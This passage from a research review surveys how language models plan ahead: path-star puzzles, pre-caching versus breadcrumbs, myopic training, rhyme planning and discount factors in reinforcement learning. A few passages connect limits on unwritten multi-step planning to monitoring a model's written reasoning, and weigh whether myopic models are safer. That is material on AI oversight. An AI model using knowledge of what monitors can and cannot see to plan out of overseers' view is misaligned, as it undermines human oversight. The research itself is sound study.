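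Huang's team analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on an even smaller puzzle, with two arms and one node between the centre and the goal. The correct answer for the second output is the goal itself, which trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then look up the node before it. Under ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, which makes this pair of steps harder to discover. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect ordinary training to cope with arms this short, so the analysis is a better explanation of how the extra signal helps than of why full-sized models fail. However, the team found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on a five-arm graph.

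Multi-token prediction also helps in a puzzle where the path branches at every node, so a model can't rely on copying and has to use the goal for each choice. Ordinary training began to succeed on this puzzle with more data or a larger model, but multi-token prediction still did better in most settings. Ordinary training may have made progress because the choices nearest the goal pose the same problem as the first choice, with fewer steps to look ahead.

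The method also improved results on a logic problem in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Ordinary training reached 10.4 per cent accuracy, and predicting seven tokens ahead reached 87.5 per cent. On Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to make a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. A small additional network makes the state prediction using the current state and the next token. If the state and token predictions are both perfect, each state must contain everything from the past that matters for predicting the future. This training encourages pre-caching, which means computing something at one token that is useful only at later ones.

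With 200,000 training graphs, next-latent prediction solved close to 100 per cent of path-star problems on all three shapes tested: two arms with paths of ten nodes, five arms with five, and seven arms with seven. Multi-token prediction failed on at least one of them. Another method, the Belief State Transformer, solved the two smaller shapes but began to fail on the largest. Its developers had reported better results, but they used only 50 node names and a constant supply of new graphs.

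In Teoh's version of Countdown, ordinary training reached 33.1 per cent. Next-latent prediction reached 54.8 per cent when predicting one step ahead and 58.7 per cent when predicting eight steps ahead, while multi-token prediction reached 57.3 per cent with eight steps. The models made most of their arithmetic mistakes in the last equation. They had used up their numbers without getting close to the target, so they wrote a false equation that ended in the target.

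These methods bring much less benefit on ordinary text. Teoh's team trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. On standard language tests, the models averaged 58.8 per cent with ordinary training and at most 59.2 per cent with next-latent prediction. Next-latent prediction also raised perplexity, a measure of next-token error, from 10.5 to 10.8 or 10.9, and multi-token prediction raised it slightly more. Training a model to look further ahead may therefore make it less accurate on the next token, and that loss is easier to justify for puzzles than for general text.

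### How many steps a model can discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how long the arms can be before models stop finding the solution without help. They asked each model only for the first node and trained it on arms of a single length. They define depth as the number of nodes on an arm after the centre, so the arms from node 12 have a depth of three.

A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve most graphs of depth three but failed at depth four. Adding layers or making the network wider didn't help. Xu and colleagues contrast their success at depth three with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. The two results are compatible, because the earlier experiments only tested paths with a depth of four or more.

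Much larger models did only a little better. Xu's team fine-tuned several open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and these reached a depth of four or five. The team couldn't train GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, so they put solved examples in its prompt instead. With its written reasoning turned off, it reached a depth of seven. The larger models handled more arms well, so their size helped more with the number of choices than with the number of steps.

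These figures are generous because the study counts a depth as reached if a model does clearly better than chance for at least one number of arms, even if it makes many mistakes. However, the result for GPT-5.4 may understate what training could achieve.

The models could carry out longer plans than they could discover during training. Models trained at a depth of five could solve new graphs at depths of up to eight, while models trained at six, seven or eight never did better than chance. When the depth-five models failed on longer arms, they mostly named a node on the correct arm but stopped before reaching its first node.

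The limit also disappeared when models could write down their steps. After training on examples that traced the path backwards in words, they solved graphs with a depth of 20 after 20 training updates. Xu and colleagues think this gives some support to monitoring a model's written reasoning, because models may have to write out long plans. They acknowledge that the same limits may not apply outside this kind of puzzle.

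### Simplicity, signal or order

The best solution would trace back to find the first node and then copy the rest, because copying is the right way to predict every node after the first. The solutions differ only at the first node, where a model can trace back, guess or memorize, so the simplicity of the copying rule doesn't explain why the models failed.

An idealized Bayesian learner weighs description length against loss. Guessing between two arms has an expected loss of ln 2 nats, or one bit, per graph. After 200,000 graphs, guessing would therefore have to be about 200,000 bits shorter to describe than tracing back to remain the more probable solution. Memorizing avoids this loss on the training graphs, but recording the correct arm for each one also takes about 200,000 bits.

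Tracing back takes only a short loop in most programming languages. Nobody has measured how long its description is inside a network, but unless it is enormous, a learner that strongly prefers short descriptions should choose tracing back. The models that memorized seem to have learned the longer solution because training never found the shorter one.

Models do better when they meet easy problems before hard ones. This is not because early copying blocks a better rule, since GPT-2 Large failed even when it had only the first node to predict and never learned to copy. Models that trained at a depth of five could solve problems at a depth of eight, where direct training had left models at chance. Xu's team also cite earlier experiments in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look ahead at least 15 steps. These results fit the idea that training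 is path-dependent, and they suggest that a designer who wants the far-sighted solution should add shorter examples as well as more long ones.

The best explanation for the original failure is that the model had too little signal to learn from. Writing the path in reverse, hiding the answer and predicting further ahead can all work where more data and larger models did not, and each gives the model something to learn from besides the all-or-nothing choice at the centre. But how much signal a model needs depends on how it represents the graph.

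Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, show this with a version of the task in which the graph never appears in the prompt. They had the model memorize, one at a time, the connections in a single graph of up to 50,000 nodes. The model also practised finding the first node on 75 per cent of the arms. On the remaining arms, which it had seen only as separate connections, it named the first node with up to 100 per cent accuracy. Some arms were ten steps long, and the model had no other nodes on the path to learn from.

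As the model memorized the connections, it gave nodes on the same arm similar internal vectors. It could then find the first node by choosing the neighbour of the centre whose vector was most similar to the goal's, which replaced a search of up to ten steps with a single comparison. When the researchers fixed the vectors in advance to prevent this grouping by arm, the model failed to learn the multi-step task.

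The map formed even when the model trained only on separate connections, with no path-finding. Simplicity does not easily explain this. A plain table of connections would have fitted the same data, and on small graphs gradient descent could find such a table in about two steps, compared with about 100 for the map. In sparse graphs like these, the table takes between one and two times as many bits as the map. A strong simplicity prior would heavily favor a solution half as long, but a form of the map also appears in networks where the two have equal length. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the map to a tendency in simpler networks to keep the broad structure of a graph and filter out local detail. They leave open why larger networks learn the map instead of the table.

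## What preparing for later tokens is worth

Training a language model to predict only the next token doesn't make it fully myopic, because the loss on each token also affects what the model computes at earlier ones. A transformer applies the same network at every position in a text, and a mechanism called attention lets the network use the internal states it produced at earlier positions. If it predicts the fiftieth token badly, training may therefore change what it computes at the tenth.

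Let θᵢ stand for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The parameters are the same numbers at every position, so the gradient, which determines how training changes them, is a sum:

gradient = Σ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all pairs of positions with i ≤ j

The terms with i = j improve each position's own prediction, while those with i < j train a position to help with later predictions. A passage of 64 tokens has 64 terms with i = j and 2,016 with i < j. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured both groups in a model with 410 million parameters and found that the terms with i = j together produced the larger gradient throughout training, even though there are fewer of them.

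### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Researchers can partly predict later tokens from a model's internal state at an earlier token. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something now that will be useful only later. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and some of this happens to help later too. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe helps a model predict both the next word and a word twenty places later.

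A model that leaves only breadcrumbs is myopic, because it does no work for the sake of later tokens. To measure what pre-caching adds, the researchers compare the best myopic model with the best model of any kind. Write ℓᵢ(a; b) for the loss at position i when the model uses parameters a at all earlier positions and b at position i. The parameters θ* are myopic if, with the earlier positions fixed at θ*, no other choice for the present position does better:

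θ* minimizes Σ ℓᵢ(θ*; θ) over all θ

The myopia gap is then

(lowest Σ ℓᵢ(θ*; θ*) for any myopic θ*) − (lowest Σ ℓᵢ(θ; θ) for any θ)

The value of preparing for later tokens can be measured as the gap between the lowest loss a myopic model can reach and the lowest loss any model can reach. The gap can't be negative, because the second group includes the myopic models. If it is close to zero, pre-caching isn't needed for good predictions. Its size depends on the data and the design of the network, so no single figure applies to all language models.

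Researchers can estimate the gap with "myopic descent", which removes every gradient term with i < j. The model still reads its earlier states and learns to use them, but a later token's loss can no longer change how it computes them.

Wu and colleagues prove that myopic descent reaches a myopic solution under certain conditions, one of which is that the loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl. The losses of real networks don't generally have this shape, so the difference between two trained models is only an estimate of the gap.

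### A task that needs stored values

The researchers first designed a task in which pre-caching should help a great deal. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number x, drawn from a normal distribution, and a switch z that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If z is 0, the correct output is just x. If z is 1, it is

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

where n is the present position. The sine of the present number never appears in the present answer, so a model that calculates it immediately is doing so only for later positions.

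Each layer of a transformer first reads from earlier positions and then computes. In the pre-caching solution for a two-layer transformer, the first layer computes sin(10x) for the current number, and the second reads the ten previous sines and adds them up.

Storing the sines doesn't help a myopic model with its current prediction. Its second layer therefore has to read the ten original numbers and calculate the sum of their sines in a single step, which takes a function of ten inputs, while the pre-caching model needs a function of only one. For a network with a fixed number of parameters, known upper bounds on the error grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The myopic model may also have to calculate the same sine at up to ten positions.

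The table gives the losses for ordinary and myopic training, divided by p so that rarely needed sums still count. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26. The second column is calculated from the task's definition and ignores the end of the sequence, where fewer positions remain.

| p | Chance that no later position needs a given sine | Ordinary training | Myopic descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
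| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.3, the ordinary model made almost no error, while the myopic model did only slightly better than always answering zero. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even at p = 0.01, where about nine in ten of the stored sines were never needed.

The models' internal states confirm this. After the first layer of an ordinary model, the state at each position contained the sine of that position's own number, and the sines of earlier numbers appeared only after the second layer. The researchers read these values out with a linear formula, which couldn't have computed the sine itself because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation.

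Ordinary training succeeded here, although it failed on the path-star task. One likely reason is that partial progress helps here, since even a rough approximation of the sine reduces the error.

Multiplication gave a less extreme result. A model with GPT-2's design multiplied four-digit numbers by eight-digit ones correctly 99 per cent of the time after ordinary training and 26 per cent after myopic descent. Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to make them ten digits long. The zeros add no information, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. With the padding, ordinary models improved and got 99 per cent of the hardest problems right, while the accuracy of myopic models on those problems fell from 39 to 5 per cent. Myopic training does not reward a model for doing work that helps with later tokens while it predicts a zero, and the researchers suggest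 that the longer input also makes the relevant digits harder to find.

### The gain on ordinary text

Pre-caching helped much less with ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They also trained a version that could not read any earlier states.

| Training | Loss per token, in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
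| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to past states | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11 per cent less probability, as a geometric mean. Reading past states reduced the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and 1.93 in the myopic one, so breadcrumbs alone provided about 94 per cent of the benefit.

The myopic model was better at the start of a text, where it could use its whole capacity to predict the next token and few earlier states could have prepared for that prediction. It soon fell behind, and on a long sample from a collection of books its overall loss was 4.77, compared with 4.67 for the ordinary model.

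A model with a small gap could still do a lot of pre-caching if it gave up a lot of accuracy on present tokens and gained only slightly more on later ones. To check this, the researchers trained another model to predict only the next token, using past states from the ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, which is 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was giving up very little present accuracy to prepare for later tokens.

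This is encouraging for designers who want a myopic model. Wu and colleagues suggest that such models might be safer or easier to interpret, because everything they compute at a token helps predict the next one. But a myopic model that imitates a planner could still write out a long-term plan.

### Larger models and longer texts

Myopia may hurt performance more in larger models. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

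However, they didn't train these models from scratch, because their 10 million passages weren't enough for the larger ones. They started from Pythia models that had already gone through ordinary training, then continued training them with one method or the other. This could bias the estimate either way. A model might keep some of the pre-caching it had already learned, which would make myopia seem to hurt performance less than it does. It might also have too little time to find the best myopic solution, which would make myopia seem to hurt performance more than it does, perhaps especially in large models.

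The passages were again only 64 tokens long, or roughly 50 words. That is long enough for a model to prepare for the end of a sentence, but not for the end of a story or a long proof. The 2.8-billion-parameter model is also small by 2026 standards, so these results are only weak evidence about current systems.

### Useless features with other causes

A model can compute something useless at its current position for reasons other than pre-caching. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls one such reason "circuit sharing". Because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, a computation that training develops for one position also runs at others. For example, if predictions near the end of a sequence depend on the most common token so far, the model may track that token from the beginning.

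To separate the causes, they split the gradient for each internal feature into three parts: the feature's effect on the next token, its effect on later tokens (pre-caching), and everything that doesn't pass through the feature (circuit sharing). They tested this on a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Many squares make no difference to which moves are legal next. The model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the ones that mattered. The next-token part of the gradient contributed nothing measurable to learning them, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed.

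In another of their tasks, the first half of a sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed an "A" in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this by marking each token that immediately follows an "A" and then counting the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random half, and models trained without the pre-caching gradient never learned the task.

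Rofin and colleagues also found a myopia gap of 0.76 on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. This is about six times GPT-2's gap, even though the models were tiny, so the gap doesn't depend on size alone. Part of the difference from GPT-2 may come from the method, because Wu's version of myopic training still lets a later token's loss adjust the weights that attention uses to read an earlier state, and Rofin's doesn't.

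The myopic models represented simple grammar, such as parts of speech, about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for broader properties of the text. In the ordinary models, it helped produce a feature that tracked a passage's position in the original story.

The team then studied the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a Google language model. They switched off individual features and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that affected mainly the next token or mainly later tokens were more often connected with code and other formal text. But the features with relatively large effects on later tokens were less useful than others for predicting those tokens in advance. The researchers regard this as strong evidence that breadcrumbs explain why later tokens are predictable. Pre-caching could still help, since a stored intermediate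 result may improve a later prediction without revealing which token is coming.

### How far ahead the preparation reaches

How far ahead a model prepares depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed the internal states of small transformers into a limited set of codes, then measured how much information the codes for a prompt shared with the codes for each token the model generated.

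On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens, but in path-finding puzzles it stayed high along the whole path. On short paths, the prompt's codes contained more information about the second node after the start than about the first, as expected if the model worked backwards from the goal.

Each puzzle had two correct paths and one wrong one. For puzzles the model had solved, the researchers checked whether it had also represented the correct path it didn't take. The table shows how much information the model's states contained about that path before it answered, divided by the amount about the wrong path.

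| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the models had apparently represented both correct paths. Predicting several tokens at once made no consistent difference to planning, even though it greatly improved accuracy on the long paths. The amount of shared information depends on how the researchers compress the states, so they use it only to compare results within one experiment, not as a score for planning. This measure also doesn't show whether the model used the information, or whether the information came from pre-caching or breadcrumbs.

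Models that write out their reasoning also seem to look only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning from its internal state. For the next two tokens, the correct token was among the top five guesses more than half the time. The study found longer foresight only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even.

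### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a good test of planning because the last word of a line restricts the words before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

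The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the features at any other position had no effect on the final word. The features also influenced the words in between, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

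The team then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is causal evidence of planning, because changing the plan changed what the model wrote. But the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some features. The method works on a simplified copy of the model and gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

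The result doesn't show that the model was pre-caching. As with "a" and "an", it may have looked ahead only to get the next word right, since the first word of a line has to suit the rest of it. To measure how much the model plans beyond what the next word requires, researchers would need a version trained without the gradient from later tokens.

Not every model plans the rhyme in this couplet. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it to a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no sign that the model had planned the rhyme. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined with features for the sound and for the idea of compulsion.

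Larger models plan slightly more than smaller ones. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The more successful models had features that represented an upcoming word, such as "accountant", and caused the model to write "an" before it. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the rhyme becomes readable at the line break as models get larger, in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families.

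Size isn't the only factor. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), changing the rhyme at the line break works in Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters but not in Llama 3.1, a Meta model of almost the same size. Both models have a feature for words that rhyme with "night", but only Gemma's is active at the line break.

### Plans that lead to wrong answers

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in short programming tasks. They count a feature as planning only if it represents a later token and suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token before the planned one, and makes the planned token disappear. This excludes pre-caching in which the model stores a value early but uses it only at the later token, because suppressing that value wouldn't change the tokens in between.

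In one task, the model had to write a program that sorted a list of pairs by their second element. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already active for the "1" that would later select that element. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

They examined 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of the model had solved, and could classify 24 of them. The model planned in 13 and improvised in 11. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned in those 13 too, but sometimes towards the wrong token. In a task about a mathematical formula, it prepared for both the correct version and an incorrect one, and wrote the incorrect one. Suppressing the feature for the wrong plan was enough to make it write the correct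 formula.

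## Why a shorter planning horizon can give better decisions

When Gemma 2 prepared for the wrong formula, looking ahead made its answer worse. Any planner that has to estimate the results of its actions runs this risk. A planner that considers only the next reward has fewer estimates to get wrong. The myopic solution can therefore be simpler and also collect more reward, even when the designer cares about the long run. In most research on this effect, the designer sets the horizon directly, so the question is which horizon works better for the task, not which one training selects.

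Suppose an agent chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 1 now, and action B, which gives a reward of x one step later. The agent has only an estimate of x, and the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The designer values a reward one step away at 0.9 times its size, so B is the better choice if x is more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

A far-sighted planner with γ = 0.9 picks B whenever its estimate is above 1.11. A planner with γ = 0.5 picks B only if its estimate is above 2, and a myopic planner with γ = 0 always picks A. The last column of the table gives the average value that each planner loses through wrong choices, measured with the designer's discount factor of 0.9. It assumes that x is 0.5 in nine cases out of ten and 3 in the tenth.

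| Planner | Wrong if x is 0.5 | Wrong if x is 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 27% | 3% | 0.14 |
| γ = 0.5 | 7% | 16% | 0.06 |
| γ = 0 | never | always | 0.17 |

The planner with γ = 0.5 does best here because delayed rewards are usually not worth waiting for. If the two values of x were equally common, the planner with γ = 0.9 would lose the least of the three. More data also helps the far-sighted planner. With 16 times as many observations, the standard error falls to 0.25, and that planner makes the wrong choice less than 1 per cent of the time in either case.

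The risk grows with the number of delayed options. If ten actions like B each give a reward of 0.5, and the planner estimates each one independently, at least one looks better than A about 96 per cent of the time. The planner then picks the action with the highest estimate, which is likely to be one it has overestimated. Looking further ahead also requires more kinds of estimates. To look two steps ahead, a planner needs to estimate the probability of each state that might follow an action, as well as the rewards available there.

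### Counting the policies a planner might choose

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) treats this problem as overfitting, in which a learner fits chance patterns in a limited sample. The planner in the paper estimates from data how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It then picks the policy (a rule that gives an action for each state) that would be best if those estimates were exact. The task's fixed discount factor, γₑ, is used to measure how good a policy really is, but the planner may use a lower one, γ, when it chooses a policy.

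The researchers hold the rewards fixed and count the policies that could be optimal for some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one, unless two actions tie, because the action with the highest immediate reward is best wherever it leads. Errors about transitions therefore can't change which policy the planner chooses. If some state has no action with the highest possible reward, the count is at least |A|^(|S|−2) when γ is close enough to 1, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

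The number of policies that could be optimal never falls as γ rises. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a policy that is optimal at a low γ and construct a slower environment, in which each action sometimes leaves the agent where it is. With the right probability of stalling, policies rank the same in the slower environment under a higher γ as they did in the original under the low one. For γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that probability is 8/9. Any policy that could be optimal at the lower γ could therefore be optimal at the higher one too.

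The planning horizon controls the complexity of the whole set of policies the planner might choose, whereas description length measures the complexity of a single solution.

### The bound on lost value

Jiang's team prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ Rmax(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

The loss is the largest difference, across starting states, between the value of the best policy and the value of the planner's policy, both measured in the true environment with γₑ. Rmax is the largest possible reward, and |Π| is the number of policies that can be optimal at γ. The data include n samples of each action in each state. The theorem assumes that rewards are never negative and that the planner knows them.

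The first term is the loss from giving later rewards too little weight. It grows as the horizon shortens and is zero when γ = γₑ. The second term is the loss from planning with inaccurate transition probabilities. It shrinks as the horizon shortens. It also halves when n quadruples, so the best γ should rise as more data is collected.

The number of policies has only a modest effect in this formula because it appears inside a logarithm and a square root. With ten states, two actions and δ = 0.05, going from one policy to all 1,024 makes the second term only about 1.4 times as large. By contrast, raising γ from 0 to 0.99 makes 1/(1 − γ)² 10,000 times as large. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the range of values a policy can have, and the other comes from errors at one step carrying over into later steps.

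The bound is also very loose. In the same example, with Rmax = 1, γₑ = 0.99 and n = 20, no policy can lose more than 100, but the second term alone is above 8,000 at γ = 0.99. The bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it guarantees only a loss below 99.8. It shows the direction of the trade-off, but a designer couldn't use it to pick γ.

Simulations are better evidence that the effect is large enough to matter. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short trajectories of an agent acting at random in each. With γₑ at 0.99, the best γ was on average well below 0.99 for every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. This relationship held within almost every environment.

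Limited computation can also make a shorter horizon better. In another test, a planning program had an accurate simulator of a task that was too large to search completely, so it sampled possible futures. The program always earned the most with an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

One way to choose γ in practice is cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on data held back from the estimates. In experiments, this came close to the best fixed γ at each sample size. However, a small validation sample can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

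*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) derives a similar two-term bound for training language models on people's preferences between answers. Lowering the discount factor γ gives later tokens less weight. This makes the objective differ more from the true one, but reduces the performance lost to differences between the learned policy and the best one.

### A penalty on large estimates

Many learners never build a model of transitions. In temporal-difference learning, the learner estimates a state's value by adding the reward it has just received to the discounted estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering the discount factor from γₑ to γ in this method has exactly the same effect as keeping γₑ and adding the penalty

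((γₑ − γ) / 2γ) × (estimated value)²

as long as one also rescales the rewards and the learning rate. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 multiplies the squared estimate by 0.05. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero, so a few estimates that are much too high have less influence.

The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so rare states get little of it, even though their estimates are the least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore predicted that a lower discount factor would help less when the data covered the states unevenly.

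Experiments tested the prediction on randomly generated four-by-four grids, with 1,000 grids per setting. When the learner had little data, a lower discount factor greatly reduced the error in the value estimates. It helped more when the data covered the states evenly, and also in slow-mixing environments, where an agent's position depends for a long time on where it started. A short sample from such an environment represents the whole poorly, so the estimates are less reliable.

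The team then trained simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience and scored them on their total undiscounted reward. Discount factors of about 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps. Lower values generally did better with less experience, for example 0.8 for a robot called Ant. But the results varied widely between robots, and the team recommends trying several values for each task.

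These experiments also compared a lower discount factor with L2 regularization, a standard method that penalizes large parameters without shortening the horizon. On the grids, the two methods improved performance by similar amounts. On the robots, L2 regularization was sometimes better and sometimes worse. Some of the benefit of a short horizon therefore has little to do with ignoring distant rewards, and a designer may be able to get it by penalizing large parameters instead.

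### Uneven data

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, describe how planning with a lower discount factor leads to the same policy as planning with the full discount factor in an altered model, where every action has some chance of sending the agent to a random state. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 corresponds to a 1 in 11 chance of a random jump. The jump has the same expected value whichever action the agent takes, so it affects the choice between actions only by making the predictable part of the future count for less.

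The chance of a jump is the same for every action, however much data the planner has about that action. Giving a prior guess a weight of 1 in 11 is like adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action with ten real observations gets one imaginary one, and an action with 1,000 gets 100, although the second action hardly needs correction.

*The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) points out side effects of this kind. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam and colleagues, 2024) reports that discount regularization performs poorly when some actions have much more data than others, and sets the strength of the correction separately for each action in each state. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from people's preferences between recorded behaviours, similarly lowers the discount factor only where its value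 estimates vary most.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Estimation errors are especially harmful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recorded data and can't collect more. If it overestimates the value of an action that rarely appears in the data, it can't discover the mistake by trying the action.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound with the same two opposing terms. Here the cost of estimation error also depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would visit. To test this, they trained simulated robots on 50 recordings of moderately good behaviour and added up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. One of their methods, TD3+BC, gave these scores, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100:

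| Robot | Random fragments | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker | 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper | 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper | 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Half-cheetah | 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

The shorter horizon prevented a collapse on two robots, though the walker did somewhat worse with it when the data were clean. It made little difference on the third robot. With another method, COMBO, it made the half-cheetah slightly worse. Each result is an average of only three runs. When the researchers varied the number of good recordings, the best discount factor rose with the amount of data, as the bound predicts.

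A lower discount factor can also help when data are plentiful but the learning method has no other protection against overestimation. Hu and colleagues prove that lowering the discount factor is equivalent to planning for the worst case in a set of models where, at each step, the next state has a small chance of coming from an unknown distribution. In tests with a simulated hand, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score for handling a pen from 3.6 to 97.1, and lowering it to 0.9 raised the score for opening a door from 2.2 to 106.4. The hand failed to move an object to a new place with either setting.

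A planner with γ = 0.95 is still far from myopic. It gives a reward 20 steps away about 36 per cent of its full weight, compared with 82 per cent at γ = 0.99. These results support shortening a horizon that is too long for the data, but they don't show that an agent should consider only its next reward.

### When full myopia costs nothing

In some tasks, γ = 0 is safe even with perfect estimates. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) examines which features of a task limit the loss from a short horizon when the planner's model is accurate. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends this work to estimated models, with a bound that depends on how much the choice of action changes the next-state probabilities and how much states differ in value.

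If actions have no effect on what comes next, the action with the highest immediate reward is always best. Lefebvre and Durand suggest that this justifies a myopic recommender when today's recommendations don't affect the results of later ones. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service didn't meet this condition, because its recommendations changed which readers came back.

Lefebvre and Durand also found that a shorter horizon can be enough when an agent sees its situation less clearly. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states and merged some of the states so the agent couldn't tell them apart. The discount factor needed for the best long-run policy tended to fall as they merged more states, and γ = 0 was enough once all ten looked alike. In their simplified model, the agent considers all the states behind an observation equally likely, but a real agent might still be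 able to change its hidden state in a useful way.

In another experiment, agents had to learn to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon, γ = 0.98, worked best. With a little sensor noise, a shorter horizon could work better, and with a lot of noise the agents failed at every setting.

### Long tasks with distant rewards

Lowering the discount factor helps little when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its weight with a discount factor of 0.999, but only 0.7 per cent with 0.99 and less than a billionth of 1 per cent with 0.95. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) therefore rules out artificially lowering the discount factor for such tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 improved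 every agent tested on a long task of moving two simulated cubes, even though the agents learned from a fixed dataset.

If a planner ignores everything past a cut-off, there is no limit to how much it can lose. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a greedy policy receives a small reward at every step and then a penalty just past the cut-off, while a patient policy receives neither. The learner selects the greedy policy however large the penalty is. More data can't correct this, because the learner never counts the penalty.

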